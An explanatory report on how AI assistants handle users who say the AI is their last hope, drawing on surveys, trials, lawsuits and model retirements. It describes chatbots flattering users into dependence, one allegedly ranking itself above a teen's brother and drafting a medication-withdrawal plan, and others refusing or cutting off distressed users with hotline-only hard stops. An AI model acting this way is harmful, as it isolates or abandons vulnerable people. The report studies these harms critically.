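# How AI should behave when users say it is their last hope

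## What it means to call an AI your last hope

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, and Claude, made by Anthropic, answer written requests in ordinary language, at any hour and for little or no money. People use them for office work and homework, and also for illnesses, court papers, debts and grief. Some of these users tell the assistant that they have nobody else to ask. Four invented messages give an idea of the range:

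- "The specialist can't see me for four months and the emergency room sent me home twice. Now my leg is going numb. You're all I've got. What is this?"
- "Legal aid turned me down, the hearing is Thursday and my landlord has a lawyer. If you can't write my answer I lose the flat."
- "I owe 19,000 on four cards and my brother has stopped picking up. My wife doesn't know. There's only you. Which one do I stop paying?"
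- "It's 3 a.m. and I'm not waking anyone up over this again. I just can't see a reason to be here tomorrow."

Each of these is a last-hope appeal, a message in which a user says or implies that the AI is the only help they have left. The patient and the debtor say it outright, while the person awake at 3 a.m. implies it by ruling out everyone they could call. A passing compliment ("you're a lifesaver") does not count, and neither does a frightened question from someone who mentions seeing their doctor in the morning.

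The definition depends on what the user believes, which may be wrong. Legal aid has turned the tenant away, but the court may run a help desk. The patient has an appointment with a specialist, but it is four months away. The debtor hasn't told his wife about the credit cards and may never have heard of free debt advice. The person awake at 3 a.m. apparently has people to call, and they might well want to be woken. So "nobody can help me" can mean that no help exists, that it will come too late, or that the person cannot bring themselves to ask for it, and the wording alone rarely shows which.

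### Why people reach this point

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes the Goldberg-Huxley pathway, a psychiatric model of how people fail to reach care. A person in distress must pass a series of filters before treatment begins: recognition of the problem, disclosure, referral and access. Stigma, cost, waiting lists, distance and distrust can each stop someone at a filter. Bad experiences with hospitals or police make people less likely to seek help again, and some people keep quiet about suicidal thoughts because they fear a professional will have them hospitalised against their will.

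The access filter is the easiest to quantify, at least for mental health. Nearly half of US adults with a mental illness received no treatment in 2024, and more than 163 million Americans live in areas short of mental health providers, according to figures gathered in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026). *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* (Grohol, 2026) cites a national study in which only 18.5% of US psychiatrists could take new patients, with a median wait of 67 days for an in-person appointment. Roughly half the world's population lives in countries with at most one psychiatrist per 200,000 people. Even in high-income countries, between 35.5% and 50.3% of serious cases had gone untreated over the previous year, according to an older World Health Organization survey that Grohol also cites.

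A survey by Varadarajan and colleagues suggests that most people who confide in a chatbot have not been shut out of the health system. Of the 202 US adults surveyed, all of whom had had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support, 71.3% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. Asked why they had turned to AI, 62.4% said they did not want to burden or worry another person, 40.1% that they had no one they trusted to talk to, 30.7% that professional support was unaffordable, and 29.2% that it was not available soon enough. When participants named their most important reason, 49.0% chose a concern about burdening other people or being judged by them, and 18.8% chose a practical barrier to care.

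That sample came from an online research panel, and 94.6% of participants had a diagnosis, which usually has to come from a clinician. It therefore under-represents people who never received care, but it still shows that someone with a therapist and a family can call an AI their last hope.

A user who turns to a chatbot to avoid burdening their friends may be showing a warning sign of suicide risk. According to the interpersonal theory of suicide, believing that others would be better off without you is one cause of the wish to die.

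Other reasons are more concrete. In the same survey, 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional, including one participant whose husband has Alzheimer's and would have had no one to watch him during a hospital stay. Another 27.7% thought their problem was not serious enough for professional help. *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* (Vecchione, 2025) reports interviews in which people described panic attacks at two in the morning, when no friend was awake, and shame about always being the one who complains. A third of respondents in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) gave fear of judgement as a reason. LGBTQ+ participants in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) said they had no one else, and one could not afford a professional. An interviewee in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) regretted that a bot was "my main access to talking out these feelings".

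NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts the death of a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her case shows that someone can appear to have support and still confide only in an AI. Because she had a therapist, she would not have been counted in any statistic on provider shortages.

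### How many people bring such problems to a chatbot

KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had asked an AI tool for health information or advice in the past year. Of all adults polled, 29% had asked about physical health and 16% about mental health. Among uninsured adults, 30% had asked about mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults. A later KFF (2026) poll, from May, found that 29% of adults used AI for health information monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

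Most of this use is not desperate. In the March poll, by far the most common major reason was wanting a quick answer, which 65% of users gave. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for health, and that upper-income adults do so more than lower-income ones (48% against 28%). Many users are people with good alternatives. But 22% of all adults in the Pew survey used chatbots because the information costs little or nothing, 18% to ask about things they are uncomfortable discussing, and 15% to decide whether to see a doctor.

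The evidence on unmet need in general health care is thinner, because KFF put its questions about access to people who already use AI for health. Among them, 19% said a major reason for asking AI was that they could not afford a provider, and 18% that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. The first figure works out to about 6% of US adults, excluding anyone who went without care and never used a chatbot. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% cited cost. Of those who had asked about physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor, but only 42% of those who had asked about mental health saw a mental health professional, though some of the people who did not follow up presumably felt better.

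Estimates of how many people use AI for emotional support vary with the question and with who is asked. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites surveys in which 24% of US adults reported using chatbots for mental health and 8% of UK adults used AI for emotional purposes in a given week. The figures are higher among people who already use generative AI. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adult users had used it for help with their mental health, rising to almost half of those in severe psychological distress.

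Pollsters have asked less about legal and financial appeals, but company data show that people bring these questions to AI. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a model to categorize conversations from about 639,000 users. Roughly 6% of the conversations sought personal guidance, and of those, 27% were about health and wellness and 11% about personal finance. According to ThePrint's report on the same research, raters judged 94% of the legal conversations, 81% of the health ones and 80% of the financial ones to be high-stakes or extremely high-stakes. Anthropic also found that some people told Claude they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. The company calls them "people with no fallback" and plans tests with them in mind, but it did not publish how many there were.

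### What the companies have counted

The best-known figures on users in serious trouble come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimated the share of weekly active users and the share of messages that showed each of three signs of trouble. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. The last column applies the 2025 percentages to that number.

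| Sign | Weekly users | Messages | People per week, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) | about 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 1.35 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | about 630,000 |

The rows can't be added together, because one person can show several signs. OpenAI also warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods matured, and that small differences in measurement have a large effect when events are this rare. For example, suppose that 1,500 of a million users are truly at risk, and that a classifier catches 90% of them, or 1,350. If it also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users, that adds about 1,000 people, and more than two in five of the flags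 are mistaken. If that error rate rises to two in a thousand, the total number of flags grows by over 40%, even though the number of people at risk is the same. The published percentages therefore give little more than an order of magnitude.

OpenAI's own publications on the subject have not superseded its earlier prevalence estimates. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes new safeguards but gives no new estimates. Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found signs of severe user vulnerability in about one in 300. This figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's headline figure because it is a share of conversations rather than of people.

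No company or research group appears to have published a count of last-hope appeals, and the figures above can't substitute for one. Many people with suicidal thoughts have a therapist and say so, while the tenant facing a hearing on Thursday may show no sign of mental illness. OpenAI's count of users might also miss the person who sent the 3 a.m. message, because it requires explicit signs of planning or intent. For a proper count, researchers would have to look for the claim that no other help is left, across every subject, and somehow allow for people who feel this but never type it.

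### Two ways to fail, and what shapes the response

Reliance means repeatedly turning to the AI for help or support. This is fine in itself, but it becomes harmful when it displaces better help, relationships or the person's own judgement. If the person awake at 3 a.m. comes back every night for two months, finds comfort each time and so never confides in another person, the assistant has become their only support.

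The opposite failure is abandonment, which means leaving a person who asked for help with nothing usable, through refusal, deflection or withdrawal. A reply to the same message that only gives a hotline number and refuses to go on would abandon a person who has already decided not to call. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation in a moment of crisis may itself be harmful. Designers have to weigh this failure against the first, because an assistant that sends people elsewhere at the first mention of trouble will abandon some of them, while one that never does will keep some who needed to go elsewhere for help.

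A referral directs a person to a human or institution that can help. A warranted referral points to help that the person needs, can reach and has not already exhausted. A reflexive referral is a stock response to the subject of the message rather than to the person's situation. "Please see a doctor" is reflexive when a patient with a numb leg has just described two trips to the emergency room. Advising that patient to go back today because the numbness is a new symptom, and suggesting what to say at the desk, may well be warranted, even though the patient has been there before.

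Training and system prompts shape which of these replies a user gets, and product features shape what appears around it. In training, a model first learns from a very large body of text, and developers then adjust it towards responses that people, or other models applying written principles, rate more highly. The company running an app can use a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts, to tell the same model to act as a tutor, a companion or a benefits adviser. Product features include the banner with crisis resources that appears on Claude when triggered by a classifier for suicide and self-harm. The person awake at 3 a.m. sees all of this on one screen, so even a patient, well-judged reply can appear below a banner with the number they have already decided not to call.

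## How an assistant can deepen a person's reliance on it

Good replies can lead to harmful reliance, as bad ones can. Suppose the person awake at 3 a.m. ignores the banner, keeps typing and feels calmer by four. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but the person has learned that they can get relief within minutes in the middle of the night without waking anybody.

### From one rescue to a habit

The relief an assistant brings changes a person's belief about whom to turn to. When the same dread returns, they compare a friend who may be asleep, annoyed or frightened with an assistant that answered at once, and they open the app. Each night they do this, they get no practice in asking a person for help, and no friend finds out that anything is wrong. After two months, asking feels harder and there is more to explain. By then, their feeling of having nobody to call, which was partly mistaken on the first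 night, is closer to the truth.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang et al., 2026) describes this as path dependence, in which an early choice makes the same choice easier next time and makes switching harder. The same thing happens when someone confides in a colleague, gets a warm response and goes back. The paper argues that the effect is stronger with AI, because colleagues are sometimes busy or tired. It also argues that most people never set out to find comfort in a chatbot. Someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the recipient and gets a sympathetic answer. In the same way, a tenant who came for help with a court form could be describing a failing marriage a few days later.

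*Engagement-Optimized Care* examines that drift in 18 US adults who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. All 18 gave interviews, eight kept diaries for four weeks, and smaller groups joined focus groups and exit interviews over six months. Most had first used chatbots for work, school or planning. One noticed the change only after wondering why a conversation had been so upsetting. Sessions recorded in the diaries lasted from fifteen minutes to four hours. A man who cut back after long daily use described "a little bit of withdrawal" and also grieved when OpenAI removed the model behind his AI companion.

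Several participants found it hard to leave a conversation because the assistant kept ending its replies with another question. They also knew it flattered them, and many had written standing instructions telling it not to. They still kept using it because stopping meant losing support that was cheap, immediate and sometimes the only kind available.

This was a small, self-selected group, and the researchers screened out anyone in acute distress, so the study can't be used to estimate how often such drift happens. Not every participant went through the whole sequence. For most of them, the chatbot filled gaps that therapists and friends had left rather than replacing those people.

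### What OpenAI and MIT measured

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. The 981 people who completed it used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups of about 109 people, each combining one format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with one kind of conversation (personal prompts, impersonal prompts or any topic they liked).

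At the start and end of the study, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. According to Shi and colleagues, preference for humans fell by 10.3% in the group given personal prompts, and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. The changes were 5.4% and 9.5% in the group that chose its own topics, and negligible in the group given impersonal prompts. Holidays or bad weather would have affected all three groups alike, so the contrast is fair evidence that the personal conversations shifted the preference. However, the study measured only stated preference and did not track how often participants called friends.

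The group with personal prompts also ended the month slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than the free-choice group, though slightly lonelier. In the trial, emotional dependence meant distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. So people can come to prefer confiding in an AI without craving it, and a company that monitors only for craving will miss this preference.

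In the trial's best-known result, participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month worse off on all four main measures, after adjustment for their initial scores, age and gender.

| Measure (scale) | Average at first measurement | Regression coefficient for daily time |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | 2.22 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people (0–5) | 3.23 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1–5) | 1.45 | +0.10 |
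| Problematic use of the chatbot (1–5) | 1.20 | +0.04 |

All four coefficients are statistically significant, but time spent using ChatGPT explains only a small part of the variation in people's outcomes. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report a correlation of −0.217 between total use and change in socialising, so use explains less than 5% of the variation in that change. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the required minimum, and the heaviest user averaged just under 28 minutes.

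These correlations can't show that heavy use caused the harm, because participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have used the chatbot more, seen fewer friends and felt lonelier, all because of the break-up. Adjusting for scores at the start doesn't correct for events during the trial. The trial also had no group without AI, so the slight average fall in loneliness and socialising across the whole sample may be seasonal. Only 981 of 2,539 recruits finished. Dependence was first measured at the end of week one, so the trial could not detect it forming in the first few days.

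Two further findings suggest that a colder or more businesslike assistant may not be safer. As daily use rose, socialising fell more steeply and problematic use rose more steeply among people using the neutral voice than among people using text. Emotional dependence also rose more sharply with long daily use when the topics were impersonal than when participants could choose them. Participants again decided how much time to spend with the assistant, but these comparisons suggest that the tenant and the debtor could also become dependent without ever discussing their feelings.

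Alongside the trial, Phang and colleagues surveyed ChatGPT users in November 2024. Of the 4,076 responses, 1,743 came from very heavy users of voice mode and the rest from a random sample of voice users. The heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, though only a minority of either group held these views. Respondents opted in through a pop-up, so the survey is weak evidence of how common such views are.

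The researchers also ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations. Most of the heavy users they examined rarely or never showed signs of emotional use, but a few showed them in more than half of their conversations. Among those with at least two weeks of activity, the signs mostly held steady or declined over time, and increased only in a small group. But people who make last-hope appeals may well be concentrated in that small group, and averages across all users would hide them.

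### Why agreement brings people back

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, 2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of cases where members of a Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

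The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got approval rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In this experiment and a similar one with written scenarios, participants trusted the approving model 6 to 9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. The researchers did not track whether participants actually came back.

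Part of the gap may reflect dislike of the other model, which told people they were wrong, because the experiments had no neutral version for comparison. Some obvious remedies also look weak. Participants who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed a person had written it, but it swayed their judgement just as much. A cooler tone did not reduce the effect either.

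*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. They either discussed personal dilemmas with an agreeable, a neutral or a challenging AI, or used no AI for the study. Participants still preferred friends and family to the AI for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the agreeable group than in the neutral group. The agreeable group was also slightly less satisfied with its social life (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although it spent just as much time with other people.

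A shorter experiment by the same team, with 592 people, suggests how people might start to practise less with others. After a single conversation with the agreeable AI, participants expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through. Both effects were small, and the evidence for this step is limited to expectations. The longer experiment changed how people felt about the company they kept but not how much they socialized, either because three weeks was too short or because the effect was too weak.

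Offering users a choice of styles would not solve the problem. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

An assistant that tells the debtor with four credit cards he is right to spare his wife the worry could harm him in two ways. It makes him more likely to come back to it, and it steers him away from the one person who could share the problem tonight.

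### Does the isolation come first?

In the month-long OpenAI and MIT trial, longer ChatGPT use predicted less socialising at the end, even among people who had started at the same level. Some of the link between chatbot use and loneliness may exist because lonely people use chatbots more, and the trial lends this some support. Participants who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT more, and those who were lonelier at the start showed more signs of emotional use in their conversations. But the correlation between initial socialising and later use was only −0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the differences in use. Differences in how much people socialised at the start therefore don't explain the result, though a crisis during the month could have led someone both to use ChatGPT more and to socialise less.

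The randomised comparisons are a better test. Because people were randomly assigned personal prompts or an agreeable model, each group should have had a similar share of lonely people, yet preferences still shifted. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the effects weren't concentrated among people with weak social networks. So although isolation helps to explain who becomes a heavy user, it can't explain why people grow closer to an agreeable model than to a neutral one.

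All these participants were paid volunteers, most had ordinary problems, and neither trial recruited people who believed they had run out of help. Isolation probably leads such people to the assistant, and evenings spent with it probably help keep them isolated. Losing touch with a friend also does far more harm to someone who has only one than to someone who has ten. So even if the isolation came first, it is a reason for the assistant to take more care.

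### What families allege

The worst outcomes are too rare for trials of this size to detect, and many became public through lawsuits and testimony. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family told the US Senate that the chatbot had gradually presented itself as his truest confidant. Shi and colleagues quote testimony that ChatGPT wrote of Adam's brother, "he's only met the version of you you let him see", and claimed that it had seen everything and was still Adam's friend.

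CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a lawsuit by a mother who alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers another case, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT took the place of a doctor and drew up the schedule she followed to come off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive.

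*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy and litigation group, had already helped to file a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California when it added four more on 14 October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026) says one of the new suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old. As of 18 October, the California courts had combined many of the earlier cases into one coordinated proceeding, which the group expected the new ones to join.

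Also on 14 October, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June, so courts in nine states are due to consider many of the same allegations. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company set out to increase engagement and build dependency.

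These are allegations. A complaint presents the plaintiff's selection from what may be months of chat logs, and the plaintiff has no duty to weigh the other causes of a death. But designers don't need to wait for a verdict to stop an assistant from ranking itself above a user's brother, because such replies are easy to recognise and no user needs them.

### Ordinary and harmful dependence

People often depend on helpers. A dialysis patient goes to the same unit three times a week, and a parent in a custody dispute may ring their lawyer every day. Reliance on an assistant does harm through what it displaces, and the number of messages is a poor guide to that. A tenant who sends sixty messages before a hearing and none afterwards has relied on the assistant heavily without being harmed.

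Some users benefit. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* valued being able to talk at any hour without being judged and getting help putting their feelings into words. The paper also cites earlier studies in which purpose-built therapy chatbots reduced symptoms of depression, although company employees with a financial stake ran several of them. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who scored high on emotional dependence after the first week were less dependent at the end of the month if they used the expressive voice rather than text. Participants who felt that the chatbot recognised their emotions also reported more socialising at the end, though this is a correlation and may only mean that sociable people rate chatbots more favourably.

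In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people felt better after talking to the agreeable AI, but the gains were short-lived. Over the three weeks, they did not feel any better understood by other people, and their emotional well-being was no different from that of the other AI groups. For someone with no other support at 3 a.m., feeling better for an hour may still matter a great deal.

Good human helpers work under constraints that limit dependence. *Engagement-Optimized Care* points out that patients try things on their own between therapy sessions, and that a good therapist will challenge a one-sided story. Therapists also answer to a professional body. A chatbot is always available and tends to agree, so its developers have to supply the limits that a therapist's schedule and training would otherwise provide. They need to look for different things in different cases, as the four users from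 the previous section illustrate.

| User | Reliance of an ordinary kind | Reliance that displaces something |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with the numb leg | Asks what the doctor's terms mean after each appointment | Describes each new symptom to the assistant and stops going back to the hospital |
| Tenant | Uses the assistant to draft an answer, then has the court's help desk check it | Skips the help desk because the draft looks finished |
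| Debtor | Rehearses how to tell his wife, then tells her | Comes back each night to hear that she needn't know |
| Person awake at 3 a.m. | Talks until calm, then rings a friend in the morning | Talks until calm, and tells the friend that everything is fine |

The two conversations in the last row could be identical word for word. They differ in what happens the next morning, and the assistant will only find out if it asks.

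## How an assistant can abandon a person, and how the two harms compare

An assistant can abandon a person in several ways. In a refusal, a tenant asks for help with an answer due on Thursday and learns only that the assistant doesn't handle legal matters. In a hard stop, the assistant gives a person awake at 3 a.m. only a helpline number and ends the conversation, so it can't ask how the next morning went. With vague advice, a debtor reads that a professional could help, but not which kind, where to find one or what to do about tomorrow's payment. Withdrawal takes away help that someone already had, either gradually during a conversation or all at once, when a company retires a model or switches off a feature.

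### Refusals and hard stops

*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2026 test of five chatbots on 30 prompts about suicide. The researchers sent each chatbot every prompt 100 times through its public website and 100 times through the programming interface (API) that developers use to build their own products. In one prompt, the user reported having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice. On their public websites, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta's Llama each answered it directly between 90 and 100 times, while xAI's Grok never did.

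Through the API, Grok answered the same plea 100 times out of 100, so the refusals probably came from something xAI had added to the website and not from the model itself. The website also answered every time when the user was worried about a suicidal friend instead of being in danger themselves.

These figures probably miss many hard stops, because a reply made up of helpline numbers and an appeal to call them could count as direct. A direct answer also isn't always better. In another prompt, which came close to a last-hope appeal, the user felt they had exhausted all options and asked whether suicide could be justified. The Claude, Grok and Llama websites answered directly only three times in 100. An assistant may be right not to argue that question, as long as it keeps talking to the person, but yes-or-no scoring can't show whether it did. Cantor and colleagues warn that refusing to engage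 "may itself carry harm" if the person leaves without any resources.

The criticism of hard stops comes from McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025), in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*. They accept that sending someone to a hotline may help, but argue that it cuts the exchange short and could be a "missed opportunity". They make this judgement in their discussion section and did not test it. Their experiment, run in mid-2024, asked three models to rate clinicians' replies to suicidal patients. ChatGPT's ratings were about as close to the experts' as those of master's-level counsellors in earlier studies, and Claude's were closer still. McBain and colleagues point out that rating replies is a different skill from responding, though a model that can recognise a good reply might be able to give one.

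McBain has since taken a fairly moderate position. In Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?* (2025), McBain objected to replies such as "I can't engage with you about that". But the reply McBain suggested instead was also short, with some sympathy, advice to contact a mental health expert and the hotline number. In RAND's *Youth Are Using Chatbots as Therapists. What Are the Risks?* (2026), McBain described chatbots that had answered some very risky questions with only an error message. McBain called this "its own sort of problem" but doubted that it still happened as often.

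Saltz and Leibowicz go further, arguing that cutting off a conversation can itself be harm when the AI had a chance to do some good, so they compare the hard stop with a better reply, not with silence. They support this with clinical practice, where telling someone to call 988, the US crisis line, does not count as a safety plan. A safety plan is a short written list of warning signs, coping steps, contacts and ways to keep dangerous means out of reach. The argument is plausible, but neither they nor McBain and colleagues followed real users to see how they fared after a hard stop and after a fuller reply.

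### Vague advice and gradual withdrawal

*The Goldilocks Zone*, published in January 2025, reports a test of five AI tools on 30 suicide-related queries each. ChatGPT gave supportive replies to 29 of the 30 but never included a hotline number. Gemini included a number in 29 replies, but only six were supportive. ChatGPT therefore tended towards vague advice, and Gemini towards the hard stop. Across all five tools, only 11% of replies included a follow-up question, such as whether the user would like guidance on finding someone to talk to.

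Withdrawal within a conversation is harder to spot, since each reply can look acceptable alone. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) had 43 therapists and trainees play fictional clients, who disclosed one more risk factor for suicide in each message, such as hopelessness or a previous attempt. As the risk factors accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the client to keep talking. The researchers worry that users could take this as dismissal and stop looking for help. Every message added a risk factor, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rising risk from that of a longer conversation. It also tested only one model, the open model OLMo-2-32b, released in April 2025.

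Newer models behave differently. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection for suicide thoughts?* A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each referral, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. Every chatbot referred the user to outside help, nearly always in its first reply and with a specific resource, but they differed in how long they persisted after refusals. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so through an average of 0.01.

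All but the three most persistent chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5% of their replies after a refusal. Hard stops therefore seem to have become uncommon, at least when researchers reach the models through an API, without the filters and instructions that a company may add to its own app. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide*, a commentary on California's new chatbot law, predicted that the law would lead chatbots to flood distressed users with crisis numbers or cut them off. Most of the models did neither in the audit, which took place after the state's referral requirement for companion chatbots took effect, though consumer apps may still do both.

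Repeating the referrals did not make them more useful. Only 173 (2%) of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help included a question about what was stopping them. Someone who gets the same advice for the tenth time has a phone number, but still has no help with whatever keeps them from using it.

The chatbots that dropped the referral sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, with a rank correlation of −0.80 across the 17 models. When one simulated user first declined a referral, Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It also asked about the user's safety, so it had hardly abandoned them, but it had moved towards becoming their only support. In all five product lines where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions, the newer one gave up on the referral sooner. The researchers can't tell why, and their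 scripted user never explained a refusal or wavered as a real person might. Still, a developer who tries to fix abandonment by training only for warmth could easily cause the harm described in the previous section.

### When a company withdraws a model

An assistant that says "I'm not going anywhere" is also making a promise it can't keep, because companies change and retire their models. The best-studied case is Replika, an app that lets people create an AI companion. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Luka, the app's maker, responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now answered, "let's change the subject".

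*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that users reacted much as people do when they lose a partner, with mourning and worse mental health. Moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. According to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), the share of forum posts related to mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% after the update. The timing suggests that the update caused the rise, but people who post during an uproar are not typical users, and the share remained small. In late March, Luka let anyone who had joined before February restore their old companion.

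A similar backlash followed in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from nine days of the #keep4o protest on X. In about 27% of the posts, users expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and in 13% they described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user called it "my safe haven", and another said that losing it without notice was a huge blow to their business. OpenAI brought the model back as an option within days. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) adds that some protesters described GPT-4o as a substitute for a therapist, and that OpenAI later announced an end to API access in February 2026.

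Lai studied posts from only 381 accounts, all written for an audience. The posts show that some people felt abandoned, but not how many, or whether those people had anyone else to turn to. A larger study of the same movement, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), identifies the handling of the transition as a separate theme, including notice periods, the pace of retirement and whether a replacement was ready.

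Companies could do much better on this point without keeping every model available. Under *Terminating a Patient-Physician Relationship* (2022), part of the American Medical Association's code of ethics, doctors considering withdrawing from a case must give the patient enough notice to find another doctor and must help transfer care where appropriate. A company could likewise announce a model's retirement date well ahead, let users keep their conversations, and use the remaining weeks to help the most dependent users find human support.

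Some control over the ending may help too. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that, in the online communities it studied, people who ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure, while those who believed the change was reversible got stuck trying to repair their companion. A company may have good reason to retire a model, for instance because its flattery leads people to rely on it. The medical rule allows that decision but covers how the person who depends on the help gets through the change.

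### What a company owes to people who depend on its assistant

The philosopher Robert Goodin offers a reason why a company might owe these people something. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), he argues that if your interests are vulnerable to my actions and choices, I have a special responsibility to protect them, and its strength depends on how much I can affect them. Many people think that special duties come from something we have agreed to, such as a promise or a contract, but Goodin argues that vulnerability explains them better. On his account, breaking a promise is wrong because the other person was counting on it, and parents have duties to a child because the child's welfare depends so heavily on what they do.

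On this view a last-hope appeal matters morally even if the user is wrong that no other help exists. If the debtor doesn't know about free debt advice, he won't call an adviser, and tonight he depends almost entirely on the assistant's reply. Telling him that free advice exists may be the quickest way to make him less vulnerable.

Goodin's theory also counts against making the assistant his only support. Goodin is especially wary of relationships in which one side has more power, the other needs what it provides to protect a vital interest and can't get it elsewhere, and the stronger side can withhold it at will. Someone who depends entirely on a chatbot is in such a relationship. So under the same principle, the company must not turn the debtor away and must also help him find other people to rely on.

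A company might object that it never agreed to look after anyone and that its terms of use rule this out. For Goodin, this doesn't settle the matter, because the duty never depended on agreement. A more serious objection is that the theory is too demanding, since a large technology company could affect the interests of almost anybody. Goodin's answer is that when several parties could protect someone, they share a responsibility to organise that protection. An AI company would then share responsibility for the tenant's case with the court, the legal aid office and the state. It wouldn't have to win the case, but it couldn't excuse itself by pointing to an office that had already turned the tenant down.

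In *Nonabandonment: A Central Obligation for Physicians* (1995), the American physicians Timothy Quill and Christine Cassel describe a commitment to care about patients and look for solutions with them throughout an illness. They object that much of medical ethics judges single acts in isolation, although each decision leads to new ones. The depth of the commitment varies with the people involved, their history and the patient's condition. It doesn't depend on the doctor having a cure, because facing an uncertain future with a knowledgeable partner is very different from facing it alone.

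Like a doctor, an assistant can decline a request without abandoning the person who made it. If it can't tell what is wrong with the patient's numb leg, it can still help them see a doctor today. Continuity is harder for an assistant to provide. A doctor takes on particular patients, remembers them and can phone them next week, but an assistant may have no record of last night's conversation, and its developer may replace it within months.

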